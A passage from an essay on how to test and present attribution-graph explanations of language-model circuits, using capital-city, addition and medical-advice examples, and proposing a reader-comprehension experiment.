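The "capital city" group had the predicted effect on all three prompts. For Atlanta, though, the model's top answer was apparently already "Georgia", which is wrong, before the intervention. Someone who saw only "Georgia 96.5%" would think the intervention had changed the answer.

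The groups named after states are less consistent. Removing "Los Angeles California" made little difference to "Sacramento", so the prose shouldn't claim that the model always relies on one such group. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats a reported score as an average over a particular population of intervention tests. Here that population is three prompts, which the author should name.

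### When agreement is built in

ADAG's table reports the model's output, which Lindsey and colleagues consider the most important thing to check. Readers learn more about the individual steps from measuring the intermediate boxes, but some of those measurements will match the graph even if the graph is wrong about the model.

The simplest case is an experiment on the replacement model. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image generator, points out that such an experiment agrees with the graph by definition, because the graph came from that model. Running the experiment on the original model removes this problem, but another remains because of how researchers make the edit.

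A feature in Haiku's graph can write to many layers. What it writes to layer 3 may partly reflect what the model did with the output of layer 2, so adding the change at every layer while the model runs could count some of it twice. To avoid this, Ameisen and colleagues use constrained patching:

1. They choose the range of layers in which to make the change. The last of these is the intervention layer.
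2. They calculate in advance what the MLPs in that range should output with the feature changed and everything else as before.
3. They hold the MLPs to those values, and let the later ones respond normally.

The attention patterns stay fixed throughout.

#### A three-feature example

Suppose a graph contains this chain:

```
A (layer 1) ───> B (layer 3) ───> C (layer 6) ───> "Austin"
```

The numbers in this example are invented. A has an activation of 4.0 and a connection of 0.5 to B, so it contributes 2.0. Other inputs add 1.0, which brings B to 3.0. B has a connection of 0.8 to C, so it contributes 2.4. Other inputs add 0.6, which brings C to 3.0.

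If somebody switches A off, B should fall to 1.0. C should then receive 0.8 × 1.0 from B and 0.6 from elsewhere, or 1.4. The researcher makes the change in layers 1 and 2, and the original model could respond in either of these ways:

| | Before | Graph predicts | Possible result 1 | Possible result 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| C | 3.0 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
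| "Austin" | 80% | Lower | 45% | 79% |

B matches in both cases because the experiment repeats the calculation behind the graph. The graph's 0.5 comes from combining what A writes with what B reads, with attention held fixed. The experiment removes what A writes and measures what B reads. Ameisen and colleagues say such direct effects are "nearly forced" to agree, and are guaranteed to if the intervention layer is B's own.

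The effect on C can differ from the graph's prediction, because the original model has to pass on the change in B. In the second result, the model doesn't pass it on. Lindsey and colleagues give two possible reasons for such a failure. The step from B to C may not exist in the original model, or a mechanism missing from the graph may outweigh it. Reporting only that switching off A weakened B would not distinguish the two results.

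The choice of layers also affects what the experiment can show. If the researcher extends the change to layer 5, the MLPs in layers 3 to 5 can't respond to B, so little or none of B's change reaches C, and the test fails even if the chain is real. For the same reason, Ameisen and colleagues expected the effect of their "Analytics" features to level off before layer 13, where the features through which they act begin, and to shrink as the range extended further.

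Researchers usually report the intervention range with the largest effect on the answer. This is a reasonable way to find a mechanism, but it makes the effect look larger than a typical range would. They should also publish results for the other ranges, or at least say how many they tried.

The open-source library *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) uses iterative patching by default, which recalculates the features inside the range as the change spreads. This captures knock-on effects that constrained patching blocks, but errors can build up because the method repeatedly converts activations into features and back. Two teams can therefore make the same intervention using different patching methods and get different results, so the caption should name the method.

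#### How well later effects match

When Ameisen and colleagues switched off every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. That is encouraging, although some of the agreement is probably built in. They also made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the effects in the two models had fairly similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is identical), but the differences grew over further layers, so a claim about a long chain needs its own test.

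*reward-lens* (2026), which studies models that score chatbot replies, found a much worse result. In one model, the components' attributions and the measured effects of changing them had an average rank correlation of about −0.26. Attributions were largest in the late layers, while effects were largest in the early layers. But this attribution counted only what each component contributed directly to the final score, whereas the influence measure in an attribution graph follows whole paths. The result therefore applies more to diagrams that keep only the arrows into the answer than to full attribution graphs.

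Another source of error in ADAG's weights is that they come from gradients, which estimate the effect of a small change, while switching a group off can be a large change. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) reviews known failures of this kind of estimate.

An experiment that holds attention fixed can't test a claim about where the model attends. This matters more now that Kamath and colleagues have added attention to the graphs. An author who draws an arrow for such a claim needs to test it with an intervention that lets the attention pattern change.

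### Adding 36 and 59

Haiku's graph for 36 + 59 has two main paths:

```
about 36, about 59 ─────> sum is near 92 ───┐

├───> 95
ends in 6, ends in 9 ───> sum ends in 5 ────┘
```

The magnitude path gives a rough size and the last-digit path gives the 5. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed each final digit in turn, the whole last-digit path weakened both times and the magnitude path stayed mostly intact, as expected from the graph.

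The outputs invite a more specific story. Without the 6, perhaps the model adds the remaining 9 to itself. Since 9 + 9 is 18, the answer should be in the nineties and end in 8:

| Digit suppressed | Story predicts | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 98 (from 9 + 9) | 98 |
| 9 | 92 (from 6 + 6) | 91 |

The first row alone would make a very satisfying example, but Ameisen and colleagues print both rows and advise taking "such numerology" with a grain of salt. If suppression replaced the last digit with a random wrong one, at least one of the two predictions would be correct about 21% of the time.

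The failure at 91 counts against the explanation that the remaining digit is doubled, but not against the two paths. The graph has no arrow that adds a digit to itself, and both outputs kept the 9 in the tens place. To test the doubling explanation properly, an author would have to write down predictions for many sums. For example, if it is right, suppressing the 4 in 34 + 27 should change the output from 61 to 64.

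Swapping in another part allows a sharper prediction than suppressing the original, because a swap specifies what should take the missing part's place. Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was active in an academic citation, where the model had to give the year of a journal volume. When they replaced it with the feature for adding a 9 and a 9, the model's answer changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected from the last-digit path.

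#### The model's own explanation

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku how it had got 95. Its reply described the method that children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. This is another prose narrative of the same calculation, and it conflicts with the graph:

| | Haiku's explanation | Graph |
|---|---|---|
| Last digit | 6 + 9 gives a 5 | 6 + 9 gives a 5 |
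| Tens digit | 3 + 5, plus the carried 1 | A rough estimate of the whole sum |
| Order | Last digits first | Both paths in parallel |

The interventions support the graph over Haiku's explanation. Interfering with the last digits left the features for the rough size of the sum mostly intact. In Haiku's explanation, the tens digit depends on a 1 carried from the last digits, so the interference should have disturbed it. To check whether Haiku uses another method when asked a full question, Lindsey and colleagues traced its answer in that conversation too and found the same set of features.

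The model may have learned to explain addition from explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process. An author therefore shouldn't use the model's explanation to fill a gap in the prose, however plausible it is. The explanation can appear beside the graph as long as readers can tell it came from the model.

#### When nothing changes

Arora and colleagues studied how Llama adds 18 and 24 and found no group that changed the most likely answer, 42, when switched off or doubled. With the group labelled "sums near 42" switched off, the model still gave 42 a probability of 93.8%.

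This doesn't prove that the groups are irrelevant, since several paths can lead to the same answer and compensate for one another. Switching off several groups at once would test that explanation. Without "correct even operand sums", the odd numbers 41 and 43 appeared among the less likely answers, at 2.8% and 1.5%, which fits the label. Without "correct even sums", however, the main new answer was 40, at 7.8%. That group seems to help distinguish one even number from another, which its label doesn't convey.

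### When a label and an effect conflict

The capitals graph contains a group labelled "not[southern capitals]", meaning that the group suppresses southern capitals. Switching it off raised the probability of "Austin" slightly, to 98.4%, as expected. On the Atlanta prompt, switching it off lowered the probability of "Atlanta" from about 34% to 26.6%, which conflicts with the label because Atlanta is also a southern capital.

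Removing the group helped "Georgia" more than "Atlanta" because, according to the longer description, the group suppresses the names of states as well as capitals. The short label left out the states.

A label can also be too narrow. In Qwen3 32B, switching off the group labeled "Sacramento S-capitals" reduced "Austin" to 1.0%, though Austin doesn't begin with S. Arora and colleagues describe the group as a broad one for capitals.

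The medical-advice study has a conflict that is harder to resolve. One of its 20 groups has the label "medication safety deflection", which suggests that removing it would make harmful answers more common. The opposite happened:

| Setting of the group | Harmful answers | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 28% | 5% |
| Off | 0% | 0% |
| Doubled | 38% | 16% |

Each row covers 50 answers. The drop to zero is too large to dismiss as chance, and only one other group had the same effect. The rise to 38% is much weaker evidence, because doubling a group made harmful answers more common for 17 of the 20 groups, and the median result was 42%.

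The label has some support. Across different versions of the prompt, the model gave fewer harmful answers when the group had a larger attribution (a correlation of −0.57). But a group can become more active when a request looks dangerous without causing the model to respond safely.

At least three explanations are possible:

| Explanation | How to test it | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
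| The label is wrong | Someone who hasn't seen the old label or the results writes a new one, then predicts the group's effects on new prompts | The new label predicts them better |
| The group is mixed | Split its 23 neurons into smaller groups and switch off each one | The smaller groups have opposite effects |
| Removing the group damages some general function | Switch it off on ordinary, harmless questions and read the replies | The model stops answering those properly too |

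None of the answers became garbled, which is evidence against the crudest kind of damage, but a readable reply can still ignore the question. Removing the other group that brought harmful answers down to zero, "urgent medication reminders", also left no incoherent answers, and Arora and colleagues think that group is responsible for following instructions in general. If the "safety deflection" group does something similar, removing it would prevent harmful advice by preventing useful advice as well.

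Because of that similarity, I think a general function is the most likely of the three, but the published numbers aren't enough to decide between them. Reading the 50 answers would be an easy first step. Until somebody runs the tests, the prose shouldn't include claims that the group deflects unsafe requests or that removing it makes the model safer.

### Reporting a disagreement

The author should first check for ordinary mistakes, such as editing the wrong layer or reading the label from the wrong row. If the disagreement survives, what to revise depends on which claim failed:

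| What happened | Revise | Leave visible |
|---|---|---|
| The effect contradicts the label | The label, in every display | The old label and the result that ruled it out |
| The output contradicts the prose but fits the graph | The sentence | The failed prediction |
| A later box doesn't change as the graph predicts | Any sentence that relies on that arrow | The arrow, marked as unconfirmed |
| The result fits no explanation, like 91 | Nothing yet | The result, marked as unexplained |
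| Nothing changes | Any claim that the model needs this group | The strength, the layers and the groups tested |

The unconfirmed arrow should stay because it may still describe the replacement model correctly. Deleting it would make the graph look as though the method had found no connection. A dashed line with a note lets readers see that the experiment's result doesn't match the graph.

If a label turns out to be wrong and nobody has a better one, a neutral name such as "group 8" is safer than a guess. A neutral name makes the diagram harder to read, but that is reasonable when nobody knows what the group does.

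An author may also want to regroup the features after seeing the results. That's fine as long as the author treats the new groups as a new hypothesis and makes new predictions on prompts that weren't used in the regrouping.

The note can be short. For the Dallas prompt, it could read: "Switching off the 'Dallas Texas' group reduced 'Austin' from 96.5% to 52.7%. We expected another state's capital to replace it, but 'Austin' was still the most likely answer. The shortcut may explain this, but we haven't tested it."

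## Testing whether readers have joined the representations

A note that an arrow is unconfirmed helps only readers who can find the arrow and tell which sentence the note puts in doubt. To test this, an author needs questions that readers can answer only by combining displays.

Separate scores for the graph and the prose can't show whether readers have joined the two, because a reader could answer every question about each correctly without realising that they describe the same steps. A general test of the mechanism can't show it either, because readers may get all their answers from one display. The children with the mixed pair in CENTS apparently did this, and their test scores looked fine.

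### Four kinds of question

Most readers already know the capital of Texas, so Haiku's circuit for 36 + 59 makes a better test than the Dallas one. Readers who fall back on carrying the 1 will tend to go wrong, because the graph has two separate paths:

```
about 36, about 59    ───>  sum is near 92  ───>  95
ends in 6, ends in 9  ───>  sum ends in 5   ───>  95
```

| Question | Right answer | Failure it detects |
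|---|---|---|
| Which arrow does this sentence describe? "The estimate of the total favours some answers over others, whatever digit they end in." | From "sum is near 92" to 95 | Matching by appearance, because "end in" resembles the labels on the lower path |
| Researchers suppress "ends in 6". Which of these three rows of results does the graph predict? | The row in which "sum ends in 5" weakens and "sum is near 92" hardly changes | Reading each display correctly but separately |
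| Which of these four graphs doesn't match this sentence? "The last digit of 59 helps to set the last digit of the answer." | The graph with no arrow from "ends in 9" | Using one display and ignoring the other |
| Does anything in the table conflict with this sentence? "The model estimates the size of the total separately from its last digit." | The row in which suppressing "ends in 6" also weakens "sum is near 92" (a false result that the tester planted) | Leaving a contradiction standing |

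The sentence in the arrow question does not use the graph's labels, because repeating them would let readers match the words without understanding either display. A version with the labels is still useful, because readers who can answer only that version are relying on the labels.

For the prediction question, the tester should mark answers against the graph and use only interventions whose measured results agreed with it. Otherwise, a reader who reasons correctly from a faulty graph will lose marks. *CausalXRL* (2026) describes a similar test, in which people learned about a game-playing program from a causal graph and then predicted what would happen a few steps later.

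An easy mistake in writing the four-graph question is to make three graphs the same and the fourth different, which lets readers pick the odd one out without reading the sentence. If each graph instead leaves out a different one of the four arrows that lead into the middle boxes, the pictures alone give no clue, and a reader who ignores the sentence will be right only a quarter of the time.

For the contradiction question, some readers need a table with no planted error. Someone who objects to everything will catch every contradiction, so the score has to include false alarms. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, used this approach with 50 people and six ways of laying out a language model's reasoning. These are the results for two of the layouts:

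| Layout | Chosen as favourite | Planted errors located | False alarms on correct reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |

The most popular layout was one of the worst for finding mistakes. But the mistakes were all inside a single piece of reasoning, so readers didn't have to compare two displays to find them.

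It is also best to start with an open question, such as "Is there anything here you would query?", because asking directly about a conflict prompts readers to compare the displays, which they might not otherwise have done.

Before using any of these questions, the tester should try it on a few people who have only one of the displays and a few who have none. If either group does better than guessing, the question doesn't require both displays.

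### A worked example of scoring

Suppose a group of readers gets these scores, which are invented:

| Questions that need | Share correct |
|---|---|
| The graph only | 0.90 |
| The prose only | 0.80 |
| Both | 0.45 |

To answer a question that needs both displays, readers have to understand the relevant part of the graph, understand the relevant sentence and connect the two. If connecting them caused no further errors and mistakes on the two displays were independent, the expected score would be 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72. The actual score is 0.45, and 0.45 / 0.72 = 0.625, so readers who had understood both parts connected them about five times in eight.

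The assumption of independence matters little here. Weak readers may well struggle with both displays, which would make the mistakes overlap. Readers would understand both parts 70% of the time if the mistakes never overlapped and 80% if they overlapped as much as possible, so the gap is between 0.25 and 0.35 whatever the overlap.

It is less safe to assume that the parts are equally difficult in all three kinds of question. If the combined questions used harder arrows and sentences, on which readers would have scored only 0.75 and 0.65, the expected score would be 0.49 and the gap would almost disappear. Testers can guard against this by building each combined question from an arrow and a sentence that also appear in the single-display questions.

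Guessing changes the result too. If every question has four options, a reader who knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest will score

$$\text{score} = k + \frac{1 - k}{4}$$

Solving for *k* gives 0.87 for the graph, 0.73 for the prose and 0.27 for the combined questions. The expected combined score barely changes, from 0.72 to 0.73. But the estimated success rate for connecting the parts drops from 63% to 42%, because lucky guesses make up a larger share of the low score on the combined questions.

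Some of the gap might also come from tiredness or haste, since combined questions take longer and require readers to keep more in mind. But if readers can answer a combined question from what they already know, the gap will look smaller than it is.

A more direct measure doesn't assume independence. For each combined question, the tester counts only the readers who answered both matching single-display questions correctly. If 72 of 100 cases met this condition and the combined answer was correct in 45 of them, the success rate would again be 63%. Asking about the single displays first may give hints, so half the readers should get the combined questions first.

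These scores are better for judging an explanation than for judging an individual reader, because a reader who gets 9 out of 20 combined questions right could plausibly have a true success rate of about 26% to 66%.

### Studies of people using text with a picture

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to test whether people can connect an attribution graph with prose or intervention results. Some work comes close. *Circuit Oracle* tests how well AI agents, rather than people, can use attribution graphs. In *DifFRACT*, human annotators labelled 4,099 pairs of images from before and after an intervention without knowing which intervention it was, but they judged the images, not the graph. Northeastern University's *Participant Information Sheet for Exempt Research* (2025) invites people to join a study of their experiences and difficulties with interpretability methods, but the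 study is not a reading test.

*ConceptViz* (2025) describes a tool that shows a language model's features in several views. A dozen users gave it average ratings of about 4.5 out of 5. One statement they rated was that a view "helps me verify the correspondence between features and concepts", but people can agree with this without being able to verify anything. One user suggested adding an overview of the model's architecture to help people connect the interface with the ideas behind it, so the connection probably wasn't obvious.

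The best evidence on combined explanations comes from medicine. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) had 85 doctors and medical students examine 80 chest X-rays each. For each X-ray, an AI suggested a finding, such as pneumonia, and participants decided whether it was present. The AI was right 70% of the time. Each participant received the AI's advice in four forms, in random order: with no explanation, with a written explanation, with a saliency map (which colours the areas that most influenced the AI), and with both.

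Participants' average accuracy across all the cases was similar with the four versions. But when the advice was wrong, participants with text alone were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than those with both, and 6.2 points less accurate than those with the map alone. The text apparently made the wrong advice more convincing. Participants nevertheless ranked the text version best on average and the map version worst. They also thought the AI with the map was less accurate than the AI with the text, although the two were equally accurate.

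The combination of text and map worked best when the explanation and the advice matched in quality, with good advice explained accurately or bad advice explained poorly. In these cases, participants with both were 7.1 points more accurate than those with text alone and 4.5 points more accurate than those with the map alone. Kayser and colleagues take this as a sign that people integrated the two.

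That is possible, but better decisions don't prove it. A map that highlights an irrelevant part of the chest might make a clinician reject the advice without comparing the map to the text. Decisions took 43.1 seconds on average with both explanations and 42.8 with text alone, so participants can't have spent much extra time on comparison. An X-ray on which the text and the map pointed to different places would have tested integration directly.

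Fluent text has had similar effects elsewhere. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, 2022), people followed wrong advice more often when the explanation was written than when it consisted of highlights, on both medium and hard tasks. The proposed reason is that highlights are easier to check. This suggests that readers need an easy way to compare text with something else, and that text isn't dangerous in itself.

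Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, found a modest benefit from explanations that combined text with highlighted image regions. Seventy-six dermatologists diagnosed 16 images of moles and melanomas, first with only an AI's diagnosis and then with the explanation added. Their balanced accuracy, which weights moles and melanomas equally, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. Thirty-four improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. But they saw the same images in both phases, so some of the improvement may come from a second look. The text and highlighted regions always appeared together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

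*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) measured understanding only by asking people to rate their own. It showed 128 people seven charts explaining a model's predictions, with and without text written by a language model. The text raised agreement with "I understand how the model works" from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and trust in the prediction from 3.76 to 4.01. The study did not test whether participants had understood the charts or whether the extra trust was justified. One of the texts also included the claim that such charts had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%, which could increase trust even if the reader never looked at the chart.

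Turning text into a graph doesn't reliably solve the problem. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Graphionale*, gave 204 people an AI's reasoning either as text or as a graph of the argument with the same content. The table shows how the graph group's results differed from the text group's:

| Type of problem | Wrong AI answers that people corrected | Satisfaction (graph compared with text) |
|---|---|---|
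| Verbal logic | 12.7 points more | Lower |
| Visual patterns | 23.3 points fewer | Higher |

For both types of problem, people were more satisfied with the format that helped them less. Asking readers whether they like an explanation or feel they understand it therefore can't replace questions that require them to use it.

### What CUE adds

A reader who fails a combined question may have trouble with one of the displays rather than with connecting them. CUE (Cognitive Understanding of Explanations), a model that Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025) propose in *See What I Mean?*, helps to locate that trouble. It divides understanding into three stages, each of which depends on a property of the explanation:

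| Stage | Property | What to check in an attribution graph |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Legibility | Can the reader see which box an arrow leads to? |
| Comprehension | Readability | Can the reader follow a path and explain what an arrow stands for? |
| Interpretation | Interpretability | Can the reader work out what the path implies about the model? |

The model also separates knowledge of a display's conventions from knowledge of the subject. A machine learning engineer may know a lot about language models and nothing about attribution graphs, while someone who often reads flowcharts may find the graph's conventions familiar but know nothing about language models. A test should measure both kinds of knowledge, because a single question about "experience with AI" would not capture this difference.

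CUE has no stage for relating one display to another. It also assumes that readers move from perception to comprehension to interpretation in order, which Labarta and colleagues acknowledge may not be true. With several displays, readers have good reason to return to an earlier stage, for example when they learn from the prose that they misread an arrow. CUE is therefore most useful for checking each display before concluding that readers can't translate between displays.

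The evidence for the model is limited. In its main test, 455 people used coloured heatmaps to judge whether an image classifier was right. They were correct 51.4% of the time, about the same as guessing, but their average confidence was 73%. Changing the colours made no difference to accuracy. However, because accuracy was so close to chance, the experiment could hardly show whether a more legible display improves interpretation.

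### An experiment on circuit readers

A direct experiment could compare five groups. In the linked version, selecting a sentence highlights the matching boxes and arrows, and selecting a box or arrow highlights the matching sentences. The unlinked version should use the same names in both displays, because a sensible author would do that even without linking.

| Group | People | What the group is for |
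|---|---|---|
| Graph alone | 60 | Checks whether the graph is enough to answer the combined questions |
| Prose alone | 60 | Checks the same for the prose |
| Graph and prose, unlinked | 172 | The baseline for integration |
| Graph and prose, linked | 172 | Shows what links add |
| Graph and prose, linked, with interventions | 172 | Shows what interventions add |

The first two groups can be small because they should do far worse on the combined questions. The other three have to be large enough to reveal a modest difference. With 172 people in each, the experiment would have about a 90% chance of detecting an effect of 0.35 standard deviations, which is roughly the average for signals that connect text and pictures.

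Wang and colleagues calculated that they needed only 171 people across four groups, because they were looking for a larger effect, equivalent to about 0.5 standard deviations, and their design let them compare half the participants with the other half. Each comparison here involves only two of the five groups, so detecting even an effect of 0.5 would require about 86 people per group.

Adjusting for scores on a test of prior knowledge could reduce these numbers. If those scores correlated at 0.6 with the final scores, the 172 would fall to about 110. A pilot would give a better estimate. Kayser and colleagues chose their sample size by simulating the experiment with results from several pilots, and their analysis allowed for differences between participants and between images. Circuits will also vary in difficulty, so the experiment needs several.

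#### Who should take part

The most useful participants would be people who can program and have studied machine learning but have never read an attribution graph, because they resemble the newcomers these explanations are written for. An ordinary online sample would be easier to recruit, but only 8.8% of the participants in *Graphionale* had professional or research experience with AI. Researchers should randomly assign participants to groups within each level of prior knowledge, because help with making connections can affect beginners and stronger readers differently.

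There are probably too few experienced circuit researchers to fill five groups. Each researcher could instead read several circuits, each in a different version, as the clinicians did with their X-rays. But someone who learns to match displays from a linked version may carry the skill over to an unlinked one, which would hide part of the benefit of linking.

#### How long it should take

A session of about 90 minutes seems realistic. *Graphionale*'s sessions, which included a tutorial, 15 problems and questionnaires, averaged 47 minutes, and attribution graphs take longer to learn. The tutorial should end with a short quiz on each format, as in *CausalXRL*, so that the main test doesn't just measure whether readers have learned what the arrows mean.

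Giving every group the same reading time would leave those with more displays less time for each. But if people can read for as long as they like, a group might do better only because it studied longer. Setting a generous maximum and recording how long people read would at least show whether study times differed.

#### What to measure

Everyone should answer the same questions about two circuits, using their assigned version. The prediction questions have to cover interventions that the fifth group hasn't seen, or those readers could look up the answers. Every group would get the small table it needs for the contradiction questions. At least two markers should score any written explanations without knowing which group they came from.

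The prose should include one false sentence that readers can catch by checking the graph, and readers should rate their confidence in each sentence. If people with prose alone trust the false sentence as much as the correct ones, and people with linked displays trust it less, the links have helped to prevent the kind of overreliance that text caused with the X-rays.

Everyone should then get a third circuit, with the graph and prose but no links. If the linked group did better on the first two circuits but no better on this one, the links would still be worth including in a published explanation, but readers wouldn't have learned to make the connections themselves. If the advantage continued on the third circuit, authors could use links in their early examples and leave them out later.
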